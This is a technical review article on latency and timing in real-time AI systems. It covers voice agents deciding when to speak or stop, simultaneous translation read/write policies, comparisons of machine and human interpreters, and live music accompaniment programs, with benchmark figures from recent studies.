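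GPT-Live still has to divide the conversation into turns because ChatGPT shows it as separate messages and some of OpenAI's safety systems work on one turn at a time. Uberti and Malkani explain that a server reconstructs the turns from partial transcripts and timing. It keeps the newest message provisional until one speaker has been speaking long enough. The server can wait because, unlike the voice model, it can revise its output.

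Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, released on 30 November 2026, also has a voice model in front and another model behind it. Callers can change or cancel a task under way, according to 凤凰网's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model took its turn in 99.2 per cent of smooth handovers, and it can use context to recover after stopping or speaking by mistake.

A model that listens while it speaks may not recover easily from missing an interruption. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same system. The first mixed the user's speech into the stream from which the model produced its own words. If it failed to stop for an interruption, the user's words could make the rest of its reply incoherent. The second kept the user's speech in a separate memory, which largely avoided this problem, but it answered questions less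 well than the first.

### Fast replies against patience with pauses

A full-duplex model still has to trade speed against the risk of interrupting the user. To measure this trade-off, Chang, Liu and colleagues converted Qwen3-Omni, a turn-based speech model, into full-duplex versions that worked in chunks of different lengths. They recorded how long each version took to reply and how often it stayed quiet during an artificial pause in the user's speech.

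| Length of chunk | Delay before replying | Pauses in which the model stayed quiet |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 0.52 s | 21.3% |
| 160 ms | 0.54 s | 19.0% |
| 320 ms | 0.71 s | 25.5% |
| 640 ms | 1.01 s | 55.1% |
| 1,040 ms | 1.38 s | 61.6% |

One likely reason is that a model working in shorter chunks makes more decisions. With 80 ms chunks, it decides about 12 times during a one-second pause whether to start talking. If each decision carried an independent 5 per cent risk of a false start, the model would interrupt 46 per cent of such pauses, compared with 5 per cent for a model that decided once. A longer chunk also contains more evidence, and may include the moment when the user starts talking again.

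The second converted model, LLaMA-Omni 2, didn't follow the same pattern. With 100 ms chunks it replied after 0.75 seconds and stayed quiet in 74.5 per cent of pauses. With 800 ms chunks it replied after 1.45 seconds and stayed quiet in 70.8 per cent. Longer chunks therefore don't always reduce interruptions, and a model can reply fairly quickly while still staying quiet in most pauses. However, LLaMA-Omni 2 was much worse than the first model at answering questions, so this doesn't yet show that a highly capable model can do both.

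A model that seldom speaks can also appear to recognise when a speaker is only pausing. Freeze-Omni, another model in the comparison, stayed quiet in 69.4 per cent of pauses but replied to only 34.5 per cent of finished turns.

Conversion also lowered Qwen3-Omni's score on a broad test of spoken ability, from 86.8 to 70.1 for the version with 80 ms chunks. That version's score for following instructions fell from 80.7 to 37.2. Even the version with the longest chunks scored only 73.0 overall. This loss helps explain why designers pair a full-duplex model with a stronger one that runs in the background.

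### Stopping before an interruption is complete

When a caller interrupts an agent, an agent that waits for the end of the caller's sentence before stopping will talk over the caller. Suppose the agent is reading out Thursday appointments and the caller says, "Actually, could you look at Friday, because my sister's visiting on Thursday and I said I'd pick her up." The agent has good reason to stop talking once the caller says "Friday".

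HiThink Turn is trained to find that point. Chen, Yang and colleagues call the words up to it the "minimal intent-sufficient prefix", the shortest opening part of an utterance that shows the speaker wants a response. To create training examples, they split each utterance into phrases and gave a language model the first phrase, then the first two, and so on. They used the first version that the model judged to be a request as an example of an interruption, and located its last word in the recording to find when the agent should stop. The detector processes sound in 240 ms chunks. It also receives a signal showing whether the agent is speaking, because the same words can call for different actions when the agent is talking and when it is listening.

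Chen, Yang and colleagues measured the benefit by keeping the detector's predictions the same and changing only how the system acted on them. When the system waited for a complete request, it responded to 89 per cent of interruptions, and its successful decisions took 3.38 seconds on average. When it could also act on an unfinished request that already made the intent clear, it responded to 98 per cent, and the average fell to 1.32 seconds. Two other systems in the comparison stopped sooner, after 0.45 and 0.57 seconds, but responded to only 77 and 85.5 per cent of interruptions.

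Here the agent can reasonably stop before the caller has finished, because it can resume if it was wrong. Changing the booking after "Friday" would be much riskier, since the caller might go on to say "or no, Monday".

An agent that stops readily may also stop for speech that wasn't meant for it. When the user spoke to somebody else, HiThink Turn carried on or resumed in 87 per cent of cases, and Google's Gemini Live in 99 per cent. With other voices in the background, HiThink Turn did so in 60 per cent of cases and Gemini Live in 30 per cent.

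### What a delay costs the user

If people didn't mind waiting, designers could choose the setting with the longest pause before a reply. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested how delay affects people using a typed chatbot. They divided 240 people into groups that used the same model, GPT-4o, but waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each answer. Half the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and half did advice tasks, such as finding gaps in a memo about a job offer.

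People who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds. Participants often took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking, although some long waits made them frustrated or doubtful about the AI's reliability. The length of the wait had little effect on how they used the chatbot, but the type of task did affect it, and people doing creative tasks sent more prompts.

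The delay was artificial, so the slower answers involved no extra thought. A company could therefore make its assistant seem wiser just by slowing it down, which would waste users' time and encourage unwarranted trust.

The shortest wait in the experiment was 2 seconds, about ten times the usual gap between human speakers, so these results don't show that a voice agent can safely take that long to reply. A caller who hears nothing may also wonder whether the agent is still there, whereas someone typing to a chatbot knows that the message was sent. The experiment suggests that people judge a wait partly by what they think is causing it. Callers might accept several seconds of silence if they know the agent is comparing appointments, but find the same silence strange after asking whether the clinic is open on Monday.

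### Responding without giving an answer

People often make a sound before they have an answer, or without intending to give one. A *backchannel* is a short response, such as "mm-hm", that shows the listener is following and lets the speaker go on. A *filler*, such as "um", starts a person's own turn while they prepare the rest of it. A voice agent can use either to react quickly without committing to any content, but a filler commits it to taking the turn, so "um" would interrupt the clinic caller if they were only pausing.

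An agent also has to recognise backchannels from the user. If it treats every "mm-hm" as an interruption, it will keep stopping in the middle of its answers. In the comparison by Chen, Yang and colleagues, HiThink Turn continued or resumed after 95.9 per cent of users' backchannels, and Moshi after 6 per cent.

A filler can cover part of the time a language model needs to write its reply. Earlier studies found that a ready-made "hmm" improved people's impression of the wait, but repeating the same one can sound monotonous or out of place. *Real-time short-response selection for spoken dialogue systems* (Ohnaka, Onishi and Yoshino, 2026) therefore presents a system trained to choose from a set of short recordings. The system uses voice activity projection to decide when to speak, then compares its representation of the conversation so far with its representation of each recording and plays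 the closest match. It doesn't wait for a transcript or a language model, so choosing adds almost no delay.

The system chose the same words as the human speaker in 15.7 per cent of 14,446 responses from everyday Japanese conversations, compared with 6.4 per cent for a random choice and 7.6 per cent for a language model. It did better on backchannels (19.5 per cent) than on the openings of full replies (4.5 per cent). An exact match is a strict test, because "I see" and "right" may fit equally well. Listeners didn't rate the choices, so it is unclear how often the system would sound odd.

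Fillers can cover only a short wait. Uberti and Malkani found that GPT-Live's voice model could keep a conversation going briefly while another model worked, but could not hide a very slow response, so they also had to speed up the background work. A filler's wording can also mislead. GPT-Live uses "got it" as an acknowledgement, and a caller who hears that after asking to move an appointment to Thursday may hang up believing it has been moved.

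## Translating a sentence before it ends

A voice agent needs to know when the caller has finished, but a live translator can't wait for the end of a speech that may last an hour. Many times in each sentence, it decides whether to listen to more of the speech (*read*) or produce the next word of the translation (*write*). The rule it uses to choose is its *read/write policy*.

### Staying a fixed number of words behind

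The best-known policy, wait-*k*, dates from 2018 and comes from Ma and colleagues. The system reads *k* words, then writes one word for each new word it reads. When the speaker reaches the end of the sentence, it writes whatever is left. Take the Chinese sentence *Bùshí zǒngtǒng zài Mòsīkē yǔ Pǔjīng huìwù*, word for word "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet". With *k* = 2, the translation goes like this:

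| Latest word heard | Words heard so far | Word written | Has the speaker said it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| president | 2 | President | Yes |
| in | 3 | Bush | Yes |
| Moscow | 4 | met | No |
| with | 5 | with | Yes |
| Putin | 6 | Putin | Yes |
| meet | 7 | in | Yes |
| (end) | 7 | Moscow | Yes |

The system writes "met" three words before the speaker says the Chinese verb, *huìwù*. It has learned from many sentence pairs in which the Chinese begins with a person in a place and the English continues with "met". Ma and colleagues got this result by training the model on unfinished sentences. A model trained only on complete sentences produced nonsense when they ran it two words behind the speaker.

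To compare policies, they defined *average lagging*, the number of source words by which a translation trails one that keeps perfect pace with the speaker. Let *g*(*t*) be the number of source words the system has heard when it writes word *t*, and *r* the number of translated words per source word. Then:

average lagging = (1/*τ*) × the sum, from *t* = 1 to *τ*, of [*g*(*t*) − (*t* − 1)/*r*]

Here *τ* is the position of the first word the system writes after hearing the whole sentence. The average leaves out later words, because the system no longer has to wait for input before writing them. In the example, *r* is 1 and *τ* is 6. When the system writes each of its first six words, it has heard 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 words. Subtracting 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 leaves 2 each time, so the average lagging is 2.

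A translator that didn't guess the verb could write "President Bush" after two words, wait for the other five, and then write the rest. The three terms would be 2, 1 and 5, for an average of 2.67. Waiting for the whole sentence would give 7. Not guessing adds only two thirds of a word to the average, but the listener hears nothing new while the speaker says five words.

Translation quality fell when the system lagged fewer words behind the source sentence. Ma and colleagues measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches human translations. Scores are comparable only within one test. From Chinese to English, their system scored 43.2 when it waited for the full sentence, 41.0 when nine words behind, 36.7 when three behind and 34.1 when one behind.

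A system that starts a fixed number of words behind the speaker also falls further behind if the translation is longer than the original. English translations use about 1.25 words for each Chinese word, so a system that started three words behind would still have eight words to write when a 20-word Chinese sentence ended. Ma and colleagues corrected this by letting the system write five words for every four it read.

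### How often the system has to guess

In *Adaptive Policy with Wait-k Model for Simultaneous Translation*, Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2023) measured how much guessing each lag requires. Their *k-anticipation rate* is the share of translated words that a system *k* words behind would have to write before hearing the matching source word. Word *t* counts if it matches a source word in position *t* + *k* or later. In the Bush sentence, "met" is the third English word and matches the seventh Chinese word, so it counts at *k* = 2. It is the only one of the seven English words that does, so the rate is 14 per cent. At *k* = 1 four of the seven count, and at *k* = 5 none do.

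These rates are for ordinary translations made without time pressure, but a live system can choose an easier word order. Ma and colleagues had people examine 100 of their system's translations in each direction and count the words it actually anticipated.

| Direction and lag | Anticipation rate in ordinary translations | Words the system anticipated | Anticipated words that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
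| German to English, 3 words | 15.2% | 4.5% | 26% |
| German to English, 5 words | 8.5% | 1.5% | 56% |
| German to English, 7 words | 5.1% | 0.6% | 60% |
| Chinese to English, 3 words | 12.0% | 2.5% | 55% |
| Chinese to English, 5 words | 6.3% | 1.5% | 56% |
| Chinese to English, 7 words | 3.6% | 0.6% | 67% |

The first column of rates comes from Zhao and colleagues, and the other two come from Ma and colleagues. The two groups used different texts and counted differently, so the gap between their rates is only a rough guide to how much guessing a system can avoid.

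When translating from German, the system that stayed three words behind the source guessed wrongly on about 3.3 per cent of all the words it wrote. With a five-word delay, that fell to about 0.7 per cent. The accuracy figures for a seven-word delay are probably based on only a dozen or so guesses.

A guess can also be partly right. In the German sentence about Congress from the first section, the reflexive pronoun *sich* helped the system produce "agreed" three words early. But the system also had to guess the auxiliary verb, and it wrote that Congress "has not agreed" when the speaker said Congress could not agree.

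Newer models probably guess better than these did, but some sentences need more than a short fixed lag. One English sentence in Ma and colleagues' tests described the largest fire in the health system "since the founding of new china", a phrase that Chinese puts near the beginning. The system, translating three words behind the English, filled that place with "in recent years", which was fluent but wrong. It could not have worked out the right period from the words it had received, and Ma and colleagues conclude that a good policy would have waited until the very end.

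### Waiting until the next word is safe

An adaptive policy waits longer where the sentence is more uncertain. Zhao and colleagues built one that tests whether hearing more would change the next word of the translation. During training, they calculated the model's probabilities for that word twice, once from the words so far and once from the complete sentence. If the two sets were nearly the same, the word was safe to write. A live system doesn't have the complete sentence, so they trained a small extra network to predict the difference, and the system writes the word when the predicted difference is below a threshold. This follows the same reasoning as the earlier stopping rule, that more input is worth waiting for only if it might change the decision.

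From German to English, their policy scored 29.2 at an average lag of 3.25 words, while a fixed policy using the same translation model scored 27.2 at 3.12 words. They had to force their policy to write after four reads in a row because it otherwise waited too long on German. It did much better when they supplied the true differences instead of the predicted ones, which suggests that predicting the effect of the missing words is still the weak point.

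Many recent systems use a policy called AlignAtt to decide when to translate. As a translation model produces a word, its attention weights show how strongly it is drawing on each part of the speech. If the part with the most weight is in the most recent audio, where the speaker may be halfway through a word, the system drops the word it was about to write and waits for more audio. Otherwise it writes the word. The method needs no retraining, so engineers can use it to turn a good model for finished recordings into a live translator.

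Early versions relied on a kind of attention that chat-style language models don't have, because those models process the source and the translation as one sequence. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, found a substitute in Google's Gemma-4. For each pair of languages, they selected the eight attention heads, small parts of the model, that best tracked which source word each translated word came from. The model drafts up to 16 tokens at a time, and the system keeps only the tokens before the first one that seems to depend on speech beyond the last completed word.

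They entered it in the 2026 contest of IWSLT, the main conference on spoken-language translation. Translating the development talks from English to German, it scored 28.8 BLEU at an average lag of 2.0 seconds and 32.6 at 3.5 seconds. The organisers' own system scored 22.4 at 1.8 seconds and 26.3 at 2.6 seconds. An offline run, which didn't have to commit early, scored 38.6, so committing early at an average lag of two seconds lowered the score by about ten points. The organisers' system had the higher BLEU scores for translation into Chinese.

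Attention shows where a translated word came from, which isn't quite the same as showing whether the speaker will contradict it. In Ma and colleagues' sentence about the missing Saudi reporter, a model could write "concerned" while attending to "missing", a word it had heard much earlier. AlignAtt might accept "concerned" even though the speaker was about to say "dissatisfied".

Another approach builds the policy into the translation model itself. In *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment*, Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Hikari, to produce either text or a "wait" symbol for every 80 ms of sound. The wait symbol becomes more probable when the next word is uncertain. Hikari paused for nearly two seconds while translating an English sentence with a long relative clause into Japanese, then wrote the translation in a burst.

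At the other extreme, a policy can try to get ahead of the speaker. Tăsădan, Tomanová and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Adaptive Policies for Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation*, tested two rules on sound arriving in 320 ms chunks. Under the first, the model writes once its attention to the newest chunk falls below a threshold. Under the second, it also writes as soon as that attention stops falling or begins to rise, a sign that the chunk is becoming useful to the model.

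From Spanish to English, the second rule reached an average lag of −311 ms. A negative figure means that the output ran ahead of the perfectly paced translation on average, not that every English word came before its Spanish counterpart. Quality fell sharply:

| Rule | Average lag | Best BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Second rule | −0.3 s | 17.3 |
| First rule | 0 to 0.5 s | 21.2 |
| First rule | 1 to 1.5 s | 23.3 |
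| First rule | Over 3 s | 24.8 |

Cutting the lag from under half a second to below zero lowered the score by 3.9 points, slightly more than the system gained when the lag rose from under half a second to more than three seconds. None of the policies tested achieved a negative lag when translating from French or German. The Spanish sentences averaged only about six seconds. The model was also small, and a larger one might lose less.

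### Captions that can change

All these policies produce *append-only* output, which the system can add to but never change. Spoken translation has to work this way, but a captioning system can use *re-translation*, translating the recent speech again each time more sound arrives and replacing the text on the screen. It could show "President Bush in Moscow" and change it to "President Bush met with Putin in Moscow" when the verb arrives. An early guess then does less harm, but the text *flickers*, changing while people are reading it. Fuxa and Macháček kept their system append-only to avoid this flicker.

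Until recently, researchers had trouble comparing the two approaches because the standard testing program, SimulEval, could not handle deleted words and was designed for short clips. *Simulstream* (2025) introduced a toolkit that handles both kinds of output and long recordings, and the 2026 IWSLT contest used it.

For that contest, Sharipov Ortega and Macháček (2026), in *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation*, ran Canary, a billion-parameter model, both ways on the development talks.

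| From English | AlignAtt, longer lag | AlignAtt, shorter lag | Re-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German: BLEU | 31.7 | 20.7 | 23.7 |
| German: lag | 3.8 s | 1.7 s | 2.9 s |
| Italian: BLEU | 43.6 | 34.8 | 35.5 |
| Italian: lag | 3.3 s | 2.0 s | 2.7 s |

Sharipov Ortega and Macháček count this as a clear win of about eight points for AlignAtt. Part of that lead came from AlignAtt waiting 0.6 to 0.8 seconds longer. If AlignAtt's quality rises steadily between its two settings, its lead at the same lag would be nearer four points. They also searched for the best AlignAtt settings but left re-translation on its defaults. AlignAtt was probably still the better choice for this model, but the result doesn't show that append-only output is better in general. The scores also leave out flicker, so they don't measure how much the changing text would bother a reader.

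### How interpreters avoid guessing

Human interpreters have more options than reading and writing. Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Toward Machine Interpreting* what machines could learn from the literature on interpreting. Interpreters should start early, but only when they are confident that they can finish the sentence without an awkward stop. They don't need to know everything the sentence will contain if they choose an opening that leaves several ways to continue. They therefore prefer simple structures and avoid beginning with a subordinate clause, which limits what can follow.

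An interpreter of the Bush sentence could say "President Bush was in Moscow", add "with Putin", and finish with "for a meeting". These pieces follow the Chinese word order, so the interpreter doesn't have to guess the verb. If the speaker had ended with "dine" instead of "meet", only the last piece would have changed.

Short sentences help in the same way. A passive such as "the bill was rejected by" lets the interpreter put off naming who rejected it. A general term can replace details that would take too long to say, for example "electrical appliances" for "spin dryer, cooker, and vacuum cleaner". Interpreters also leave out minor points and sometimes anticipate what the speaker will say. Sperber and colleagues warn that these last methods can reduce quality, though they may be better than rushing to catch up.

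At the start of a speech, an interpreter may say "ladies and gentlemen" even if the speaker hasn't, so that listeners know the interpretation is working. The addition is safe because it doesn't commit the interpreter to anything about the content.

When interpreters are unsure, they can tell the audience, for example by adding that the speaker may have said "revenue". If the speaker said "million" but plainly meant "billion", the interpreter may correct it silently or point out the doubt. Interpreters who have already said the wrong thing must correct it aloud, which takes time but gives listeners the right information.

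In *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation*, Zhang and Nakamura (2025) tried to give a language model some of these methods. Besides reading more of the source and writing more of the translation, the model could cut a long sentence in two, drop fillers and repetitions, summarise, or replace a repeated phrase with a pronoun. The prompt included the quality and delay each action had achieved in earlier trials, and the model chose among the actions as it translated.

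The comparison method was the "salami technique", which slices a sentence into pieces and translates them in the original order. On talks from English to Chinese, a model that could cut and drop scored 62.8 with an average lag of 0.77 seconds, compared with 57.2 and 0.80 seconds for slicing alone. From English to German it scored 50.0 against 47.5, again with slightly less delay. In "it cannot be used for many projects on GitHub", slicing left "on GitHub" at the end, where it sounds wrong in Chinese, while the other model put it in the right place.

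The model used the scores in its prompt. When Zhang and Nakamura falsely raised the quality score and lowered the delay score for summarising and cutting, the model chose those actions more often. The lag fell and quality dropped only a little.

These lags aren't comparable with a human interpreter's 2 to 5 seconds, because the model received a perfect transcript one word at a time. The timing method also let each word be spoken as soon as its source word had arrived, whereas an interpreter would wait for a complete unit of meaning. No listeners judged the speech. Leaving out words that a speaker corrects is also harder live, because the system can drop "New York" from "New York, no, Boston" only if it hasn't already said it.

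### Machines and professionals in 2026

Commercial live translators now work continuously. OpenAI's developer guide, *Realtime translation*, describes a service that translates directly from streaming audio and needs no signal that a turn has ended. Developers keep sending audio, including silences, and add each new piece of text to the end of the transcript. According to the model's product page, *gpt-realtime-translate*, translated speech comes back while the original is still arriving, at 3.4 cents a minute. OpenAI doesn't say in the guide how the service decides when to wait or how long the lag typically is, but it advises developers to measure delay separately from quality.

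Koshkin and colleagues did measure it, comparing GPT-Realtime-Translate, Google's Gemini 3.5 live translation and their own Hikari. Besides BLEU they used COMET, a learned score that is more sensitive to meaning and fluency. The results on about two hours of scientific talks in English were:

| System | German: BLEU | German: COMET | German: lag | Japanese: BLEU | Japanese: COMET | Japanese: lag |
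|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 live translation | 43.7 | 0.88 | 2.0 s | 40.4 | 0.70 | 2.0 s |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | 38.2 | 0.90 | 3.9 s | 31.5 | 0.76 | 4.5 s |
| Hikari | 39.1 | 0.80 | 1.6 s | 44.6 | 0.66 | 3.1 s |

They ran 15 such tests, on five sets of recordings in each of three languages. Gemini was faster than GPT-Realtime-Translate in 14 of them and had the higher BLEU score in 13, but GPT-Realtime-Translate had the higher COMET score in 14. Waiting longer may have helped it convey the meaning, although models from two different companies will differ in much more than how long they wait. On one set of YouTube videos, GPT-Realtime-Translate's lag into Japanese reached 8.7 seconds, well beyond a human interpreter's usual range. Network and server delays were generally under a second, so they explain little of this lag.

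Hikari has good BLEU scores but low COMET scores, so it is risky to judge it by BLEU, which measures matching words, alone. Koshkin and colleagues don't treat the BLEU scores as proof that Hikari translates better, and suggest that people should judge the difference.

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, November 2026) compared five commercial products, including those of Tencent and Microsoft Teams, with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. All interpreted two recordings from English into Chinese: a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Ding split each recording into two parts. Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, counted errors of meaning, treating five minor errors as one major error.

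On the prepared speech, the best system scored 7.0 on both parts, beating 22 of the 26 people on the first part and 21 on the second. The two weakest systems did worse than everybody. On the interview, the best system score on each part was 14.4, worse than the professionals' averages of 7.9 and 9.1. The best system beat only three people on the first part and ten on the second.

Interpreters and machines also made different mistakes. On the second part of the speech, the best system made four major errors of meaning, while the eight strongest interpreters averaged 1.2. The system had no minor omissions or omissions from lists, while those interpreters averaged 5.9 minor omissions and another 4.5 from lists. The strongest interpreters seem to have protected the main message by leaving out details. The eight weakest were less selective, averaging nine major omissions compared with 1.5 for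 the strongest eight.

In the interview, Amodei said of the models' progress, "that march has just been constant", and four of the five systems translated "march" as the month. One system combined "thank you for having me" with the interviewer's "Not at all" and translated them as thanks to the host for not making the guest attend in person. OpenAI's guide recommends a separate audio track for each speaker, which should help prevent systems from combining different speakers' words.

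Misrecognized speech accounted for four of the best system's five major errors on the second part of the speech, but only 18 per cent of its major errors on the first part of the interview. Better speech recognition would therefore help it little with this kind of conversation. It would need to use context better, and getting more context may mean waiting longer before translating.

The comparison partly favors the systems because they could rewrite their captions as the speech went on, and Ding scored the final text, whereas the interpreters couldn't erase anything they had said. Ding also didn't measure delay, so a system may have reached its score by correcting early mistakes that the audience had already read. The interpreters had help from an automatic transcript in half their performances, but the pattern was the same without it. Each kind of speech had only one speaker, so the gap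 between the two kinds may also be partly due to differences in how Sunak and Amodei talk.

When an interpreter omits something, the listener gets less information, but a fluent mistranslation gives the listener wrong information and no reason to doubt it. Ding suggests that equal scores are therefore a poor guide to equal reliability, though the study didn't test listeners' understanding.

Ding left out OpenAI's and Google's translators, so we can't tell from that study how they compare with professionals. A different contest tested whether translation keeps what speakers are trying to do with their words, as well as what the words mean. Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026) found in *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation* that the best system entered still scored 1.2 points below people on a five-point scale.

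## Playing music alongside a person

An accompanist who is unsure what comes next can't listen for another second, as an interpreter can, without missing the beat. Players can tolerate a delay of 30 or 40 ms, but most programs take longer than that to recognise a note, choose a chord and produce the sound, so they have to choose the chord before the pianist plays the note.

### When the program has the score

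Early accompaniment programs avoided most of the guessing because they had the written music. *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 184 systems that play with musicians, describes *score following* as the focus of early research. The program matches the soloist's notes to the score to work out which bar the soloist has reached, and plays a prepared accompaniment in time. *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* cites examples including Roger Dannenberg's 1984 algorithm, Arshia Cont's Antescofo (2008) and Christopher Raphael's Music Plus One (2010).

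A score follower still has to anticipate, but only the timing. If the soloist's last two beats were half a second apart, the program schedules the next chord half a second after the second beat. If the soloist then slows down by 5 per cent, the chord comes 25 ms early, which is about as much as players can tolerate. It is still the right chord, and the program can use the soloist's next note to correct its tempo.

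Improvisers have no score to follow. Some programs reduce the uncertainty by fixing the chord sequence in advance, as musicians do when they improvise on a jazz standard. Without a fixed sequence, the program has to predict what the pianist will play as well as when, and a wrong guess can produce a chord that clashes with the melody.

### How far ahead the program must predict

*Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* uses two quantities to describe the problem. *Future visibility* is the offset between the latest input the model has received and the moment it is generating music for. At −0.4 seconds, the model generates the sound for a moment 0.4 seconds after its latest input. A positive value means the model has already received what the musician plays after that moment, which is possible with a recording but not on stage. *Chunk length* is the amount of music the model produces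 each time it runs.

If future visibility is *f* and the chunk length is *k*, the model produces the accompaniment from time *t* to *t* + *k*. It bases this on the musician's playing up to *t* + *f* and its own accompaniment up to *t*. A live system has to meet two conditions:

- Latency: *f* is negative, and its size is at least the system's delay plus a safety margin.
- Throughput: generating a chunk takes no longer than playing it.

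Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) point out in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that a program can produce music faster than the music plays and still react too late for a performer.

Suppose a model takes 50 ms to start, plus 0.4 seconds to generate each second of music. Capturing the sound, sending it to the model and playing the result add 60 ms, and the designer allows a margin of 90 ms for slow replies. A half-second chunk takes 250 ms to generate, which makes the total delay 310 ms. With the margin, the model must predict 400 ms ahead. The chunk finishes playing 900 ms after the most recent sound the model received, which is almost two beats at 120 beats a minute.

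| Chunk length | Time to generate it | Start of chunk, after latest input | End of chunk, after latest input | Does it keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ms | 450 ms | 600 ms | 1,600 ms | Yes |
| 500 ms | 250 ms | 400 ms | 900 ms | Yes |
| 100 ms | 90 ms | 240 ms | 340 ms | Only just |
| 50 ms | 70 ms | 220 ms | 270 ms | No |

Short chunks let the model react sooner if the pianist changes key, but 100 ms chunks leave only 10 ms to spare each time. A run of slow chunks would soon use up the safety margin.

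*Real-Time Language Model Jamming* measured a similar trade-off on real networks. Its system, StreamMUSE, receives notes as data instead of sound and divides time into sixteenth notes, which last 125 ms at 120 beats a minute. The test used 64 existing pieces in place of live players. When the program requested three sixteenths of music from a cloud server every sixteenth, it had something ready to play only 1 per cent of the time. Requesting 15 sixteenths every four sixteenths raised this to 99 per cent. But at this setting, the notes it played came from requests made about 0.45 seconds earlier on average, so they were not based on any of the melody played since.

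Requesting more music at a time can lower the success rate. With the server on a PC in the same building, increasing each request from nine sixteenth notes to 15 cut the rate from 78 to 28 per cent, because each request took longer to compute. When everything ran on one machine, the program could request three sixteenth notes of music at every sixteenth note and succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

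### How prediction affects the music

*Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* tests how much prediction harms the accompaniment by training a separate model for each of 13 values of future visibility, using 145 hours of synthesised music with several instruments. Each model heard a mix of some instruments and generated the part of another, in chunks of 0.02 seconds. Another model, COCOLA, scored how well the new part fitted the mix. The original parts scored 61.3, and parts paired with a mix at random scored 47.9.

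| Latest input the model heard | COCOLA score |
|---|---|
| 1 s before the moment it was generating | 50.3 |
| 0.2 s before | 50.5 |
| 0.1 s before | 50.8 |
| Up to that moment | 52.3 |
| 0.1 s after | 55.0 |
| 1 s after | 55.6 |
| The whole recording (best offline model) | 60.4 |

Only the setups in the first three rows are possible in a live performance. A model predicting 0.2 seconds ahead scored 19 per cent of the way from random pairing to the original parts. One that was given 0.1 seconds of future audio scored 53 per cent of the way, probably because the start of a note already reveals its pitch and timing.

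The researchers then replaced the mix with one from an unrelated piece. This did not change the scores of models predicting 0.2 seconds or more ahead. These models were mostly continuing their own music, and their output depended hardly at all on the other players. Longer chunks made results worse in the live settings because more of each chunk came after the last audio the model had received.

In a listening study, 24 people compared pairs of ten-second accompaniments without knowing where they came from. They tended to prefer accompaniments from models given more of the music. The model predicting a second ahead did significantly worse than the one given the music up to the present moment. It also won fewer comparisons than random pairing, though that difference may be due to chance. The study used earlier versions of the models, which always received all the other instruments because of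 an error in preparing the data. This made their task easier, so the poor result for predicting a second ahead is more striking.

Human musicians routinely predict music well enough to play together, so unpredictability alone probably doesn't explain these results. The researchers blame the training. The models learned from finished pieces, which contain no wrong guesses or recoveries, but had to build on their own mistakes when generating.

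### ReaLJam: showing the musician the plan

ReaLJam adds chords to a melody played in a web browser and shows the musician the chords planned next. For example, a pianist playing at 120 beats a minute might see the chords for the next four beats, with the first two beats already committed.

After the pianist's first note, the program listens without playing, normally for eight beats. One beat before this period ends, a model that can take in the whole melody so far writes chords for it. The pianist never hears these chords, but they give the live model a sensible passage to continue from.

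The browser then sends the server the melody, the chords already played and the chords on the screen. The server can't change the chords for the next two beats, so it predicts the melody the pianist will play over them. It uses this prediction to choose chords for the third and fourth beats. The browser shows these provisional chords faintly, in place of the earlier ones, and immediately sends another request. A provisional chord can therefore change several times before it is two beats away and becomes fixed.

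Most replies arrive within the length of a sixteenth note at 150 beats a minute, so the program can revise its plan almost continuously. If a reply is late, the browser keeps playing the chords it already has. But the program can't revise chords it has already committed to, so if the pianist suddenly changes key, the chords for the next second will still be in the old key.

The chords come from ReaLchords, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that a later version adds adversarial training to discourage repetitive chords.

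### What six musicians thought of it

Scarlatos and colleagues tested ReaLJam with six experienced musicians, each in a one-hour video call. After some practice, each musician played for 45 seconds with standard settings, then played eight more times for the same length, each time with one setting changed. The musicians compared each of these eight performances with the first, saying which was more interesting, which was more enjoyable, which gave them more control, and in which the model adapted better. Finally, they played once with any settings they liked.

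The standard commit time was four beats. Since the screen also showed four beats, no visible chord could change. The researchers compared this with commit times of two beats and zero, scoring each answer 1 if it favoured the shorter time, −1 if it favoured four beats and 0 if the musician noticed no difference. The average was 0.08 for two beats and 0.21 for zero. Each average covers only 24 answers, so 0.21 means that five more answers favoured zero beats than favoured four. For the last performance, three musicians chose zero beats and one chose two, while the other two presumably stayed with four.

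With no committed beats, the chords often changed rapidly and unnaturally as the model revised its plan. Committing four beats made the plan much more stable. Even so, one musician thought chords chosen "just in time" were more accurate, and another felt that the program would "step on your toes".

The musicians also disagreed about the display. One struggled to keep the melody in time with the chords when the screen didn't show the chords, and another hardly looked at the screen. Five of the six found the music more interesting with the chords hidden because it surprised them, but the surprise also made it harder to play along. In the last performance, five of the six chose to see the chords.

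In the final survey, the musicians gave ReaLJam 4.3 out of 5 for enjoyment, but only 2.7 for both control and how well it adapted to their melody. Having little control may have been part of the fun, since one musician mentioned "moments of unexpected joy". Another liked it best when the program played the chord they had in mind, which suggests that better prediction would have made the sessions more enjoyable. Several also complained that the program did little to follow musical structure, such as coming to rest at the end of eight bars.

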